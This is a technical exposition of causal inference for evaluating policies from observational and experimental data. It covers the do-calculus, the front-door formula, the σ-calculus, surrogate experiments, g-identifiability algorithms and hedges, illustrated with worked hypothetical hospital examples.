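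The decomposition shows that a policy's value is identifiable if the joint effect P(y, s | do(x)) is. Bareinboim and colleagues trace this result to a 2004 paper by Jin Tian, who then applied it to sequences of decisions in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012), first published in 2008. The converse is less obvious, because the unidentifiable parts of the joint effect might cancel in the sum. Correa and Bareinboim (2019) proved it in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, so the policy's effect on the reward is identifiable from the graph and the observational distribution exactly when the joint fixed-action effect is. Their proof assumes positivity and treats the world under the policy as a second population that differs from the first only in how actions are chosen.

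It matters that the condition is about the joint effect on reward and context. For example, suppose a scan gives a result of 0 or 1, and doctors choose between two drugs, also numbered 0 and 1. One hidden cause affects both the scan and the choice of drug, and another affects both the scan and recovery. The drug may affect recovery, but the scan result itself does not. In the records, all four combinations of drug and result are equally common, and patients recover exactly when the drug's number matches the scan result.

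Rule 2 gives P(recovery | do(drug)) = P(recovery | drug) = 0.5, so a policy of always using the same drug is worth 0.5. The records and the graph don't determine the value of matching the drug to the scan, because two different hospitals could produce the same records. In one, the scan reveals the patient's type and each drug cures one type, so every patient recovers under the matching policy. In the other, the drugs do nothing. Half of the patients have mild cases and recover anyway, the patient's ward determines the drug, and the scan result equals the drug's number in mild cases and differs from it in severe ones. The matching policy is then worth 0.5, even though every patient in the records whose drug matched the scan recovered.

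### The front-door formula

The front-door graph is the best example of what the rules can do. In it, a hidden confounder affects both the action and the reward, but the analyst can still compute every policy value from the log.

Imagine a clinic that gives a drug to some patients (X = 1) and not to others (X = 0). The drug affects recovery (Y = 1) only by lowering a hormone, and a blood test a week later shows whether the hormone is low (W = 1). Doctors prefer to give the drug to fitter patients, who recover more often anyway, but nobody records fitness. The graph is X → W → Y, with a two-headed arrow between X and Y to represent the effect of fitness on both. It has no direct arrow from X to Y because the drug works only through the hormone, and no two-headed arrow at W because fitness does not affect the hormone.

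A policy here can only be a probability π(x) of giving the drug, since the clinic has recorded nothing before the decision. The redrawn graph is the chain X → W → Y, so the hormone is an ancestor of the reward and the analyst needs P(y, w | do(x)). Bareinboim and colleagues derive it as follows:

1. P(y, w | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), w) · P(w | do(x)), by the definition of conditional probability.
2. = P(y | do(x), w) · P(w | x), by Rule 2. Without the arrow out of X, the only path from X to W runs through Y, which is a collider.
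3. = P(y | do(x), do(w)) · P(w | x), by Rule 2 in the other direction. Without the arrows into X and out of W, nothing connects W with Y.
4. = P(y | do(w)) · P(w | x), by Rule 3. Without the arrows into X and W, nothing connects X with Y.
5. = P(w | x) · Σ_{x′} P(y | do(w), x′) · P(x′ | do(w)), by splitting the patients according to the drug x′ that the doctors gave them.
6. = P(w | x) · Σ_{x′} P(y | w, x′) · P(x′ | do(w)), by Rule 2. Without the arrow out of W, the only path from W to Y runs back through X, and holding X fixed blocks it.
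7. = P(w | x) · Σ_{x′} P(y | w, x′) · P(x′), by Rule 3. Setting the hormone cannot change which drug the doctors gave earlier.

Step 3 adds a do, even though the goal is to remove them, because the drug's effect on recovery is confounded but the analyst can work out the hormone's effect. Once both variables are set, step 4 can drop the drug.

Weighting by the policy and taking the mean over y gives

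E_π[Y] = Σ_x π(x) Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_{x′} E[Y | w, x′] · P(x′)

The symbols x and x′ both range over the two options. The policy under evaluation chooses x, which determines how likely the hormone is to be low. The doctors chose x′, which the analyst uses only as a stand-in for fitness when comparing patients with low and high hormone levels.

Now suppose that half of the patients got the drug, so P(X = 1) = 0.5. The hormone was low in 20% of patients without the drug and 80% of patients with it, so P(W = 1 | x) = 0.2 + 0.6x. The recovery rates follow E[Y | w, x] = 0.1 + 0.5w + 0.3x:

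| Drug | Hormone | Recovery rate in the records |
|---|---|---|
| No | High | 0.1 |
| No | Low | 0.6 |
| Yes | High | 0.4 |
| Yes | Low | 0.9 |

The raw recovery rates are 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 without the drug and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8 with it, which suggests that the drug raises recovery by 60 percentage points.

For the front-door formula, one first finds the effect of the hormone. Averaging over the doctors' choices, a high level gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25 and a low level gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. The drug changes how often patients end up at each level:

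E[Y | do(X = 0)] = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35

E[Y | do(X = 1)] = 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.65

The drug's real effect is 30 percentage points, half the difference between the raw averages. A policy that gives the drug with probability p has value 0.35(1 − p) + 0.65p = 0.35 + 0.3p.

We can check this with a model that fits the records. Suppose half of the patients are fit, the doctors treat exactly those patients, and the recovery rate is 0.1 + 0.5w, plus 0.3 for fit patients. If the clinic gives everyone the drug, half of the patients are still fit and 80% have low hormone levels, so the recovery rate is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, which matches the formula.

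The drug is the better option by both the raw averages and the correct values, but the size of its effect matters once side effects are counted. If the side effects are as bad as a 0.4 drop in the recovery rate, giving the drug looks better by the raw averages, but withholding it is better by the correct values. Comparing the estimates with the clinic's actual results would not reveal the error. The raw averages give an estimated value of 0.2 + 0.6p for a policy that gives the drug with probability p. At p = 0.5, the doctors' own rate, this equals 0.5, which is both the clinic's actual recovery rate and the policy's correct value. The estimated and correct values differ only for policies that use the drug more or less often than the doctors did.

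The result depends heavily on the missing arrows. In the table, the recovery rate is 0.3 higher for patients on the drug than for others with the same hormone level. The graph has no direct arrow from drug to recovery, so under the formula this difference is due entirely to fitness. An analyst who assumed that the drug also affects recovery directly, and that there is no hidden confounder, would attribute the 0.3 to the drug and accept the raw averages. The missing two-headed arrow between drug and hormone matters just as much. If the drug had no effect, and 80% of fit patients but only 20% of unfit patients had low hormone levels, the records could be identical, and both options would have a value of 0.5. The graph would then need a two-headed arrow between X and W, and step 2 of the derivation would fail.

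### Rules for policies themselves

With the decomposition, the analyst breaks a policy into fixed actions and then applies the do-calculus. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) gives rules, called the σ-calculus, that apply to policies directly. The symbol σ_X stands for the mechanism that determines X. It can be idle, meaning that X follows its usual mechanism, or it can set X to a constant, to a function of other variables, or to a random draw whose probabilities depend on other variables. One example in the paper is a policy that reduces smoking among people under 21 by 90%, a more realistic proposal than do(nobody smokes).

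The σ-calculus also has three rules:

- Rule 1: P(y | w, t; σ_X) = P(y | w; σ_X) if W d-separates Y from T in the graph redrawn for σ_X.
- Rule 2: P(y | z, w; σ_X, σ_Z) = P(y | z, w; σ_X, σ′_Z) if W d-separates Y from Z in the graphs redrawn for both mechanisms, σ_Z and σ′_Z, without the arrows out of Z.
- Rule 3: P(y | w; σ_X, σ_Z) = P(y | w; σ_X, σ′_Z) if W d-separates Y from Z in both redrawn graphs without the arrows into Z, with the same exception as before for members of Z that affect W.

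Rules 2 and 3 let the analyst replace one mechanism for Z with another. Switching to the idle mechanism brings the expression one step closer to something computable from the log. The proof adds a switch node to the graph, with an arrow into Z, that selects between the two mechanisms. Rule 2 applies when the switch gives no information about Y once Z and W are known, and Rule 3 applies when it gives none even if Z is unknown. If the only mechanisms are constants and the idle one, the three rules reduce to the do-calculus.

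Redrawn graphs need extra care for two reasons. First, an intervention do(x) only removes arrows, but a policy can also add them, because it may consult variables that did not influence the action before. Second, everyone has X = x under do(x), so conditioning on X = x changes nothing, whereas under a policy the people with X = x are a selected group.

The smoking policy shows both. In the example's graph, smoking used to depend on risk factors such as peer pressure, and age had no direct influence on it. Under the policy, age directly influences smoking. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose half of a group of people with the same risk factors are under 21, and 40% of each age group smoke. Among the young, 1% of smokers and no nonsmokers later fall ill. Among the older people, 11% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers do. Before the policy, the illness rate among smokers is 6%. Afterward,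 only 4% of the young smoke, so most smokers are older, and the rate among smokers rises to about 10%. Yet smoking is no more dangerous than it was, and the illness rate in the whole group falls from 2.7% to 2.52%.

An analyst who checked only the old graph would conclude that the illness rate among smokers with given risk factors stays the same. In the new graph, age affects both smoking and illness, so Rule 2 does not apply unless the analyst also holds age fixed. With x for smoking, z for risk factors, w for age and P* for the new policy, Correa and Bareinboim obtain

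P(y; σ_X) = Σ_{w,z} P(w, z) Σ_x P*(x | w, z) · P(y | w, z, x)

Rule 3 justifies taking the first factor from existing data, and Rule 2 justifies doing the same for the last factor. The middle factor comes from the policy.

Experts had overlooked the need to check both graphs. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Pearl, 2013; first published with James Robins in 1995) considers a patient whom two physicians treat in turn. The second physician consults observations made between the treatments, and the patient's history and disposition to recover are partly hidden. If a plan fixes both treatments in advance, the graph and the records determine the patient's chance of survival. For years the accepted view was that they also do so if the second treatment depends on the observations. Correa and Bareinboim disprove this by constructing two models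 with the same graph and records in which such a plan has different results. The plan adds an arrow from the observations to the second treatment, which makes the observations an ancestor of survival. The analyst therefore needs the treatments' joint effect on the observations and survival, which is not identifiable. The example of the scan and the two drugs has the same problem.

The decomposition and the do-calculus already cover every policy whose value can be computed from a graph and an ordinary log. In that setting, the σ-calculus only shortens the derivation and provides a built-in check against the mistake about the two physicians. It becomes more useful when some of the data come from experiments that themselves followed a policy, since its rules can convert one policy's data into another's without going through fixed actions.

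### Completeness and algorithms

The rules are sound, so any formula derived with them is correct if the graph is. But an analyst who can't remove the last do-operator from an expression can't tell from soundness alone whether the quantity is unidentifiable or whether they missed a non-obvious step, like the third one in the front-door derivation.

The do-calculus is complete, meaning that whenever an effect is identifiable from the graph and the observational distribution, a formula for it can be derived using the three rules and ordinary probability algebra. If no such derivation exists, no other method can compute the effect from the same graph and data. Shpitser and Pearl proved this for conditional effects, such as P(y | do(x), z), and in a companion paper for unconditional ones. Together with Correa and Bareinboim's result on joint effects, this means that the do-calculus is enough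 to determine, for any policy, whether its value is identifiable. The 2020 paper that introduced the rules of the σ-calculus proved only that they are sound. Correa and Bareinboim (2020) proved completeness the same year in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, for a broader problem in which the data may come from several environments.

The completeness theorems apply when the analyst knows only the graph and the distributions, and assumes nothing about the form of the functions. An analyst who also knows that every effect is linear, for example, may be able to compute a value that the do-calculus cannot derive.

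A completeness theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but gives no method for finding it, and searching through sequences of rules by hand is impractical for large graphs. Algorithms avoid this search by dividing the graph into groups of variables connected by two-headed arrows. The observational distribution splits into one factor for each group, and every factor can be computed from the data. The algorithms then try to use these factors to build the ones that the target effect requires.

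In the front-door graph, the groups are {X, Y} and {W}. The effect of X on Y requires a factor for W alone and a factor for Y alone. The factor for W is P(w | x), since W is already a group by itself. The group {X, Y} has the factor P(x) · P(y | w, x), and because this graph has no arrow from X to Y, the algorithm can sum over x to get the factor for Y alone, Σ_{x′} P(y | w, x′) · P(x′). Multiplying the two factors and summing over w gives the front-door formula without the insight needed at step 3. If there were an arrow from X directly to Y, the algorithm could not separate Y from X, so it would stop and return the part of the graph responsible. From that part, one can construct two models that prove the effect is unidentifiable.

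Tian's 2004 paper also included an algorithm for conditional effects, but Shpitser and Pearl found a graph with only four variables on which it wrongly classifies an effect as identifiable. The error does not affect the decomposition of policies into fixed actions, which uses only algebra. Shpitser and Pearl's own algorithm first uses Rule 2 to turn as many of the observed conditions as possible into actions. It then identifies the joint effect on the outcome and the remaining conditions, and divides to get the conditional effect.

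These algorithms find the formula quickly. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of nodes and edges in the graph. The σ-calculus also has an algorithm, with a running time of order n⁴z for n variables and z available distributions, so a graph with ten times as many variables takes at most about ten thousand times as long. Evaluating the formula can take far longer than finding it. A sum over 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion terms, and most of those combinations will never occur in a log of realistic size.

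## Can experiments on other variables stand in for experiments on the action?

Experiments on other variables can stand in for experiments on the action if the graph rules out certain hidden causes. The derivation uses the same three rules as before, but instead of removing every do, it can stop once the only interventions left are ones that somebody has carried out. Bareinboim and Pearl call an effect z-identifiable if it can be computed from the graph, the observational distribution and experiments on a set of variables Z. Their definition assumes that experimenters have intervened on every subset of Z and recorded all the other variables each time.

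### The sticker hospital

In a hypothetical hospital, a nurse examines each patient and puts a red or blue sticker on the file. Half of the wards use red for fit patients and the other half use blue. A treatment team, which knows each ward's code but never sees the patients, reads the sticker and decides whether to give a drug. The team tries to give the drug to the fit patients and gets 10% of cases wrong.

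The records show the sticker Z (1 for red), the drug X and recovery Y. They omit the ward's code U₁ and the patient's fitness U₂, which are both fair coins:

Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂

X = Z ⊕ U₁ ⊕ N, where N = 1 with probability 0.1

P(Y = 1) = 0.3 − 0.2X + 0.6·U₂

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The graph is Z → X → Y, with two-headed arrows Z ↔ X for the ward's code and Z ↔ Y for fitness. No two-headed arrow joins X and Y, because the team learns about fitness only from the sticker.

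The drug lowers everyone's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, so 40% of patients would recover if everyone got it and 60% if nobody did. But the drug looks helpful in the records. The team decodes the stickers well, so 90% of the patients on the drug are fit, and their overall recovery rate is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64. Only 10% of the other patients are fit, and their overall rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

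Comparing patients with the same sticker doesn't help. Red stickers go to fit and unfit patients equally often, and among patients with red stickers the two rates are again 0.64 and 0.36. This happens because the path X ← Z ↔ Y is open when the analyst ignores the sticker, and holding the sticker fixed blocks that path but opens X ↔ Z ↔ Y, where Z is a collider.

Now suppose the management puts the stickers on at random. The team still decodes them, but they no longer carry information about fitness. Half of the patients on the drug are fit, and so are half of the others. The recovery rates become 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the drug and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 without it, which are the true values.

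The do-calculus gives the general result in two steps:

1. P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), by Rule 3. Without the arrows into X and Z, nothing connects Z with Y.
2. = P(y | x, do(z)), by Rule 2. Without the arrows into Z and out of X, nothing connects X with Y.

The last expression contains do(z), which the management has carried out, and no do(x). A policy that gives the drug with probability p therefore has the value

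E_π[Y] = 0.4p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.2p

At p = 0.25 this is 0.55. The raw averages from the records give 0.36 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.43 instead, and they make p = 1 look best, although it is the worst policy available.

All of the information in the sticker experiment is in the comparison between patients on and off the drug within an arm. Patients randomly assigned red stickers get the drug half of the time and recover half of the time, and so do patients randomly assigned blue ones. The standard instrumental-variable estimate, which divides the difference in reward between the two arms by the difference in treatment, would therefore be zero divided by zero. Bareinboim and Pearl point out in a footnote that the experiment doesn't need two arms. Z can stay at one value throughout, so the management could put a red sticker on every file. In practice, they add, an experimenter may need several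 values of Z to get enough patients at each value of X.

### What the graph has to rule out

The result depends on the missing two-headed arrow between drug and recovery. Compare the sticker hospital with two others:

| How the hospital works | Records: drug / no drug | Random stickers: drug / no drug | True values: drug / no drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team decodes the stickers | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
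| The team tosses a coin, and the drug works | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.36 |
| The team ignores the stickers and examines the patients | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.4 / 0.6 |

The hospital with the decoding team and the one with the coin both fit the original graph, since an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. Their records are identical, so observation alone cannot determine the drug's value, but the sticker experiment gives different results in the two hospitals.

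The hospital whose team examines the patients doesn't match the graph, because patients' fitness directly affects both whether they get the drug and whether they recover. If the analyst can't exclude this hospital, they can no longer tell from the experiment whether the drug helps or harms. The coin-tossing team and the examining team produce the same records and experimental results, but the drug helps in one case and harms in the other.

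In the diet and cholesterol example, nobody can set the action directly. In other cases, setting it is possible but dangerous. Consider an ambulance service that wants to know how many lives its helicopter saves. Ordering flights at random would be expensive and would sometimes send a crew up in fog. A cheaper and safer experiment is to vary the priority code that the call-taker assigns to borderline calls and let the dispatcher decide as usual whether to send the helicopter. This surrogate is safer because the dispatcher keeps some discretion, but that discretion can also introduce a hidden cause. If the dispatcher sees only the code and a list of free crews, the graph may be right. If the dispatcher also listens to the call, the caller's condition affects both the flight and survival, and varying the code isn't enough. Exercise could be a similar hidden cause in the cholesterol example.

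Bareinboim and Pearl give two general conditions under which experiments on Z are enough:

- Every directed path from Z to the reward passes through the action.
- The effect of the action would be identifiable from observation in the graph without the arrows into Z.

The hospital where the team examines the patients violates the second condition. It would also violate the first if sticker color affected recovery by another route, for example because night staff check on patients with red stickers more often. The experiment would then show the drug's effect when every patient has a red sticker or every patient has a blue one. The analyst couldn't average these to get the effect under the nurse's usual stickers, because a patient's usual color is linked to fitness. If the experiments cover several variables, it is enough for some subset of those variables to meet both conditions.

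### An experiment downstream of the action

Experiments on variables between the action and the reward can sometimes make an effect identifiable when observation alone can't. Bareinboim and Pearl conclude that they can't, because their theorem also states that its conditions are necessary whenever observation alone is not enough. That part of the theorem is wrong, and a small extension of the front-door clinic shows why.

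In that clinic, a drug affects recovery only by lowering a hormone, and doctors prefer to treat fit patients. The example can be extended with a nurse's priority score, which the doctors also consult. The score reflects the patient's diet and the family's support. Diet also affects the hormone, and support also affects recovery. Nobody records diet, support or fitness. The graph is score → drug → hormone → recovery, with two-headed arrows between score and hormone, score and recovery, and drug and recovery.

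The records don't determine the drug's effect. To see this, let diet D, support S and fitness F be fair coins, and let

score = D ⊕ S, drug = score ⊕ F, hormone = drug ⊕ D, recovery = hormone ⊕ S ⊕ F

Working through the equations, recovery is always 0. The records therefore look exactly like those of a clinic where nobody can recover whatever happens. But if everyone got the drug, half of the patients would recover in the first clinic and none in the second. (As before, a 1% chance that the outcome flips would ensure positivity without affecting the argument.)

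A trial that sets the hormone by injection supplies what is missing. With s for the score, x for the drug and w for the hormone,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w [Σ_s P(s) · P(w | s, x)] · P(y | do(w))

The expression in brackets is the drug's effect on the hormone, which the analyst gets from the records by comparing patients with the same score. The last factor comes from the trial. Multiplying them is valid because, once someone sets the drug, no hidden cause affects both the hormone and recovery. The clinic fails the condition about directed paths because the hormone is downstream of the drug and affects recovery by a path that does not go through the drug. The effect can still be computed, so the two conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary.

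Correa and Bareinboim work through a similar graph, in which the experiment downstream of the action itself followed a policy. In the clinic, the trial's staff might have chosen injections partly according to whether the patient was on the drug. Patients with low and high hormone levels would then differ in drug use, and therefore in fitness. The analyst can correct for this by comparing patients with the same drug status x′ and averaging over how common each status is:

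P(y | do(w)) = Σ_{x′} P(y | w, x′; σ_W) · P(x′)

Here σ_W is the trial's injection policy. The correction requires some patients at each hormone level in both groups, but not a conventional randomized trial.

### Combining several experiments

The injection formula takes one part from the records and another from a trial. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, give a systematic method for combining data in this way. They drop the assumption that experimenters have tried every subset of some set of variables. For the joint effect of two drugs, that assumption would require a trial of both drugs together, which would measure the effect directly. They also drop the assumption that observational data exist. The resulting problem, g-identifiability, takes a graph and any list of experiments as input.

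Like the algorithms for observational data, the method uses groups of variables connected by two-headed arrows. Here the analyst forms the groups from the variables that remain once someone sets the actions. The hidden causes of different groups are independent, so the target splits into one factor for each group:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ Π_i P(cᵢ | do(all variables outside group i))

Here cᵢ stands for the values of the variables in group i, and the sum runs over every variable except the actions and the reward. Each factor in the product can come from a different experiment.

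The algorithm of Lee and colleagues proceeds as follows:

1. If some experiment set exactly the actions in question, read the answer from it.
2. Drop every variable that is not an ancestor of the reward.
3. If setting the actions cuts a variable off from the reward, treat that variable as set too. By Rule 3 this changes nothing, and it can break up groups.
4. Sort the remaining variables into groups and write down one factor for each.
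5. For each factor, go through the experiments that did not set any variable in the group. Treat the data from each one as if they were ordinary observational data from a smaller graph, without the variables that the experimenter set, and run the standard identification algorithm on them.
6. If every factor turns up somewhere, multiply the factors and sum. If one does not turn up anywhere, report failure.

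The algorithm's number of steps grows at most as mn⁴ for m experiments and n variables. Lee and colleagues prove that the algorithm is complete. When it fails, the graph contains a pattern they call a thicket, from which two models can be built that agree on all the data but disagree about the effect. The proof later needed repairs, including a positivity condition that Kivva and colleagues required. Completeness also implies that the do-calculus can derive every g-identifiable effect.

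### Two trials, neither sufficient

Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with a drug for high blood pressure, X₁, and a drug for diabetes, X₂. They want to know how prescribing both affects the risk of heart disease, Y. One trial randomized X₁ and another randomized X₂, but none randomized both. Suppose that X₁ affects heart disease only through blood pressure, W, and that X₂ affects heart disease directly, so the arrows are X₁ → W → Y ← X₂. Suppose also that hidden causes link the two drugs with each other, X₁ with blood pressure, and X₂ with heart disease.

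No experiment set both drugs, so the algorithm can't stop at step 1. Steps 2 and 3 change nothing, because blood pressure and both drugs are ancestors of heart disease. With the drugs set, no two-headed arrow joins W and Y, so each is a group by itself. The target is

P(y | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σ_w P(w | do(x₁, x₂, y)) · P(y | do(x₁, x₂, w))

Only X₁ has any influence in the factor for blood pressure, so the factor reduces to P(w | do(x₁)). The trial of the blood pressure drug measured this distribution. The diabetes trial can't supply it, because whether its patients took the blood pressure drug depended on things that also affect their blood pressure.

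The factor for heart disease doesn't depend on X₁ once blood pressure is set, so it reduces to P(y | do(x₂, w)). In the diabetes trial, nothing hidden links blood pressure with heart disease, so by Rule 2 the analyst can replace do(w) with w and read off P(y | w, do(x₂)). The blood pressure trial can't supply this factor, because its patients chose the diabetes drug for reasons linked to heart disease. The result is

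P(y | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σ_w P(y | w, do(x₂)) · P(w | do(x₁))

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that in the first trial 60% of patients without the blood pressure drug and 20% of patients with it had high blood pressure. In the second trial, the rates of heart disease were:

| Diabetes drug | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.35 |

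With neither drug, the risk is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22. With the blood pressure drug alone, it is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, and with the diabetes drug alone, it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.23. With both, it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.11, although no trial assigned the combination. The diabetes drug therefore slightly raises the risk if patients take it alone but lowers it if they add it to the blood pressure drug. A policy that gives both drugs to 60% of patients at random and neither to the rest has a risk of 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.154.

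This would no longer work if another hidden cause affected both blood pressure and heart disease. The two would then form a single group, and the analyst would need their joint distribution with both drugs set. Neither trial can provide that distribution, because each leaves one of the two drugs confounded with a member of the group.

A trial of both drugs together would measure their joint effect, but it might not show the effect of either drug alone. Lee and colleagues give the example of an internet company that varies two features of its website at once and wants to credit each team for its own feature. If the second feature has no influence on the first team's outcome, the company can calculate that team's contribution directly from the joint experiment. Otherwise, it also needs to know how often the second feature would be on without intervention, which the joint experiment can't show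 because it sets that feature itself.

### Policies that read a context

For a policy that uses a context, the algorithm has to find the action's joint effect on reward and context. It can fail to do so even when the action's overall effect is known, as with the scan and the two drugs.

It fails in the sticker hospital too. Suppose the management wants to evaluate the policy "give the drug to patients with red stickers", with the nurse handing out stickers as usual. Fitness links sticker and recovery, so they form one group. The sticker experiment can't supply the factor for this group because the management set the sticker, and the records can't supply it either. In the original hospital the policy is worth (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5, since color alone gives no information about fitness.

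Now consider another hospital with the same graph:

- For 60% of patients, the nurse uses the ward's code as before, and patients recover exactly if they are fit, with or without the drug.
- Another 20% have a condition that always gets a red sticker, whatever the ward's code. They recover at a rate of 0.4 with the drug and 0.6 without it.
- The last 20% have a condition that always gets a blue sticker. Their rates are 0.1 with the drug and 0.9 without it.
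- The team decodes every sticker by the ward's code, without error if it is blue and with a 20% error rate if it is red.

This hospital has the same records as the original and the same results when management randomizes the stickers. For example, patients with blue stickers who get the drug recover at a rate of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. But the policy of giving the drug to patients with red stickers has a value of 0.56 in this hospital, because the color carries information about who would recover without the drug. Randomizing the stickers is enough to evaluate any policy that ignores the sticker, but not this policy, which uses the sticker to decide who gets the drug.

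An evaluator may also want the expected reward within one context, which depends on a conditional effect such as P(y | do(x), s). *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) shows that computing any conditional effect is equivalent to computing some unconditional effect, and uses this to give the first sound and complete algorithm for computing conditional effects from an arbitrary collection of experiments.

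### Experiments that record only some variables

Lee and colleagues' algorithm assumes that each experiment recorded every variable in the graph, but trials often stop early or measure only the variables their sponsors care about. *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018) studies what one can infer from such data.

In their simplest example, an experiment set the action X but recorded only an intermediate outcome Z, while a separate observational dataset contains X, Z and the reward Y. Then

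P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | do(x))

if no hidden cause links the reward with the action or with the intermediate outcome. Hidden causes may still link the action with the intermediate outcome, because the experiment takes care of them.

For example, suppose a three-month trial of a drug measured only blood pressure, which was normal in 70% of patients on the drug and 30% of the others. In a registry that follows patients for years, the figures are 90% and 20%, because doctors tend to give the drug to patients whose blood pressure would have improved anyway. Survival in the registry is 80% for patients with normal blood pressure and 40% for the rest, whether or not they take the drug. The formula gives a survival rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 with the drug and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52 without it. The raw registry averages, 0.76 and 0.48, overstate the benefit by 12 percentage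 points.

For larger graphs, Tikka and Karvanen treat each experiment as if it came from a separate imaginary population, in which the unrecorded variables might behave differently. They can then use an existing algorithm for transferring results between populations. (A later section covers the further problems with experiments that really do come from another environment.) The method is sound, but it can fail on effects that are identifiable. On 10,000 random problems with six variables, an exhaustive search through the rules of the do-calculus found 1,514 identifiable effects, and the method found 1,332 of them, or 88%.

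Lee and Shpitser (2020), in *Identification Methods With Arbitrary Interventional Distributions as Inputs*, reformulate g-identifiability in a way that makes missing variables easier to handle. They call the groups districts. For each district, they check whether some experiment's graph can be reduced to that district by removing the other variables one at a time. A variable can be removed if it affects no other member of its own district. Removing it means dividing the distribution by the variable's probability given the rest of its district and that district's direct causes, much as inverse probability weighting divides by the probability of an action. An effect is identifiable exactly when every district it requires passes this test in some experiment. This criterion is equivalent to the result of Lee and colleagues.

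Lee and Shpitser give the example of estimating the combined effect of hip replacement and heart valve replacement on heart disease. Hip surgery affects the ability to walk, valve surgery affects how well the valve works, and both of these affect heart disease. A hidden cause links valve function with heart disease. If the hip trial recorded only walking, the analyst could still work out the combined effect, because the only thing needed from that trial is the effect of hip surgery on walking. Lee and Shpitser prove that their method remains complete as long as each trial records all the causes of the variables it reports, apart from those that the experimenter set.

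The problem is harder if the valve trial recorded walking and heart disease but not valve function. The district that contains valve function and heart disease is then unavailable, but the analyst can redraw the graph without valve function, so that valve surgery affects heart disease directly. The formula is then the same as for the two drugs, with walking in place of blood pressure. In general, the analyst may have to try every subset of variables that could be left out, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional variable. Lee and Shpitser left open whether a fast check exists.

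### Deciding which experiment to run

An evaluator with a budget for new experiments has to choose which to run, and there can be a great many candidates. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) counts 16,384 in a graph with only seven yes-or-no variables, since an experiment can set each variable to either value, measure it or leave it out. Finding the cheapest set of experiments that makes an effect identifiable is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper studies a related problem, also NP-hard, in which the budget may be too small to pin down the effect and the aim is to narrow its possible range as much as can be guaranteed in advance.

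The graph can at least rule out useless experiments. One test discards any experiment whose result the analyst could already compute from the records. In the original front-door clinic, before the nurse's score was added, a trial of hormone injections would have wasted money because the records already determine the hormone's effect on recovery. A second test discards experiments in which the variables being set cut the measured variables off from everything relevant to the question. Together, the tests removed between 50% and 88% of the candidates on average, across random graphs and 11 standard benchmark networks, without any numerical optimization.

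All of these methods need a graph, but Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026) try to do without one in *CIDER-FM*. They train a neural network on data from many simulated structural causal models. The network takes tables from several experiments, each marked with the variables that the experimenter set, and predicts the distribution of an outcome under a new intervention. They report that adding experimental data to observational data can improve its predictions. They also prove that a surrogate experiment can't increase an ideal Bayesian predictor's average squared error, and that the error falls by the average squared change in the prediction.

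That guarantee holds on average over the simulated models, and the network only approximates the ideal predictor. More data cannot replace the missing graph, because the coin-tossing team and the team that examines its patients produce the same records and the same results under random stickers, even though the drug's true value is 0.64 in one hospital and 0.4 in the other. Even an ideal predictor that considered only these two hospitals would have to return a weighted average of the two values, with weights that depend on how often each kind of hospital appeared in its training simulations.

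## When can the data not settle a policy's value, and what can still be said?

Even when a policy's value is not identifiable, the data usually confine it to a range, which is sometimes enough to choose a policy.

### Two models with the same records

A policy's value can be unidentifiable even in a very small model. Let U be a hidden fair coin, let the action be X = U, and let N be 1 with probability 0.1. In one model the reward is Y = X ⊕ U ⊕ N, and in the other it is Y = N. Both models fit the graph with an arrow X → Y and a two-headed arrow between X and Y.

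In the records, X always equals U, so X ⊕ U is 0 and the reward is N in both models. Each action occurs half of the time, and 10% of the records for each action show a reward. But do(x) sets X independently of U. In the first model, x ⊕ U is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected reward is 0.5 for either action. In the second model, it is still 0.1. Every policy for choosing X is therefore worth 0.5 in one model and 0.1 in the other, and we cannot tell which model is correct from any number of records. The problem is not a lack of positivity, because N ensures that all four combinations of action and reward occur.

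### Hedges and thickets

Shpitser and Pearl describe how the same trick works in larger graphs. The graph must contain a pattern called a hedge, which has two groups of variables, one inside the other. Within each group, two-headed arrows connect all the members, directly or through other members, and single-headed arrows lead from the members to a set of final variables, called roots. Both groups have the same roots, but only the larger group contains an action. Each root is either the reward or a variable that still affects the reward after someone sets the action. In the coin example, the larger group is {X, Y}, the smaller one is {Y}, and Y is the only root.

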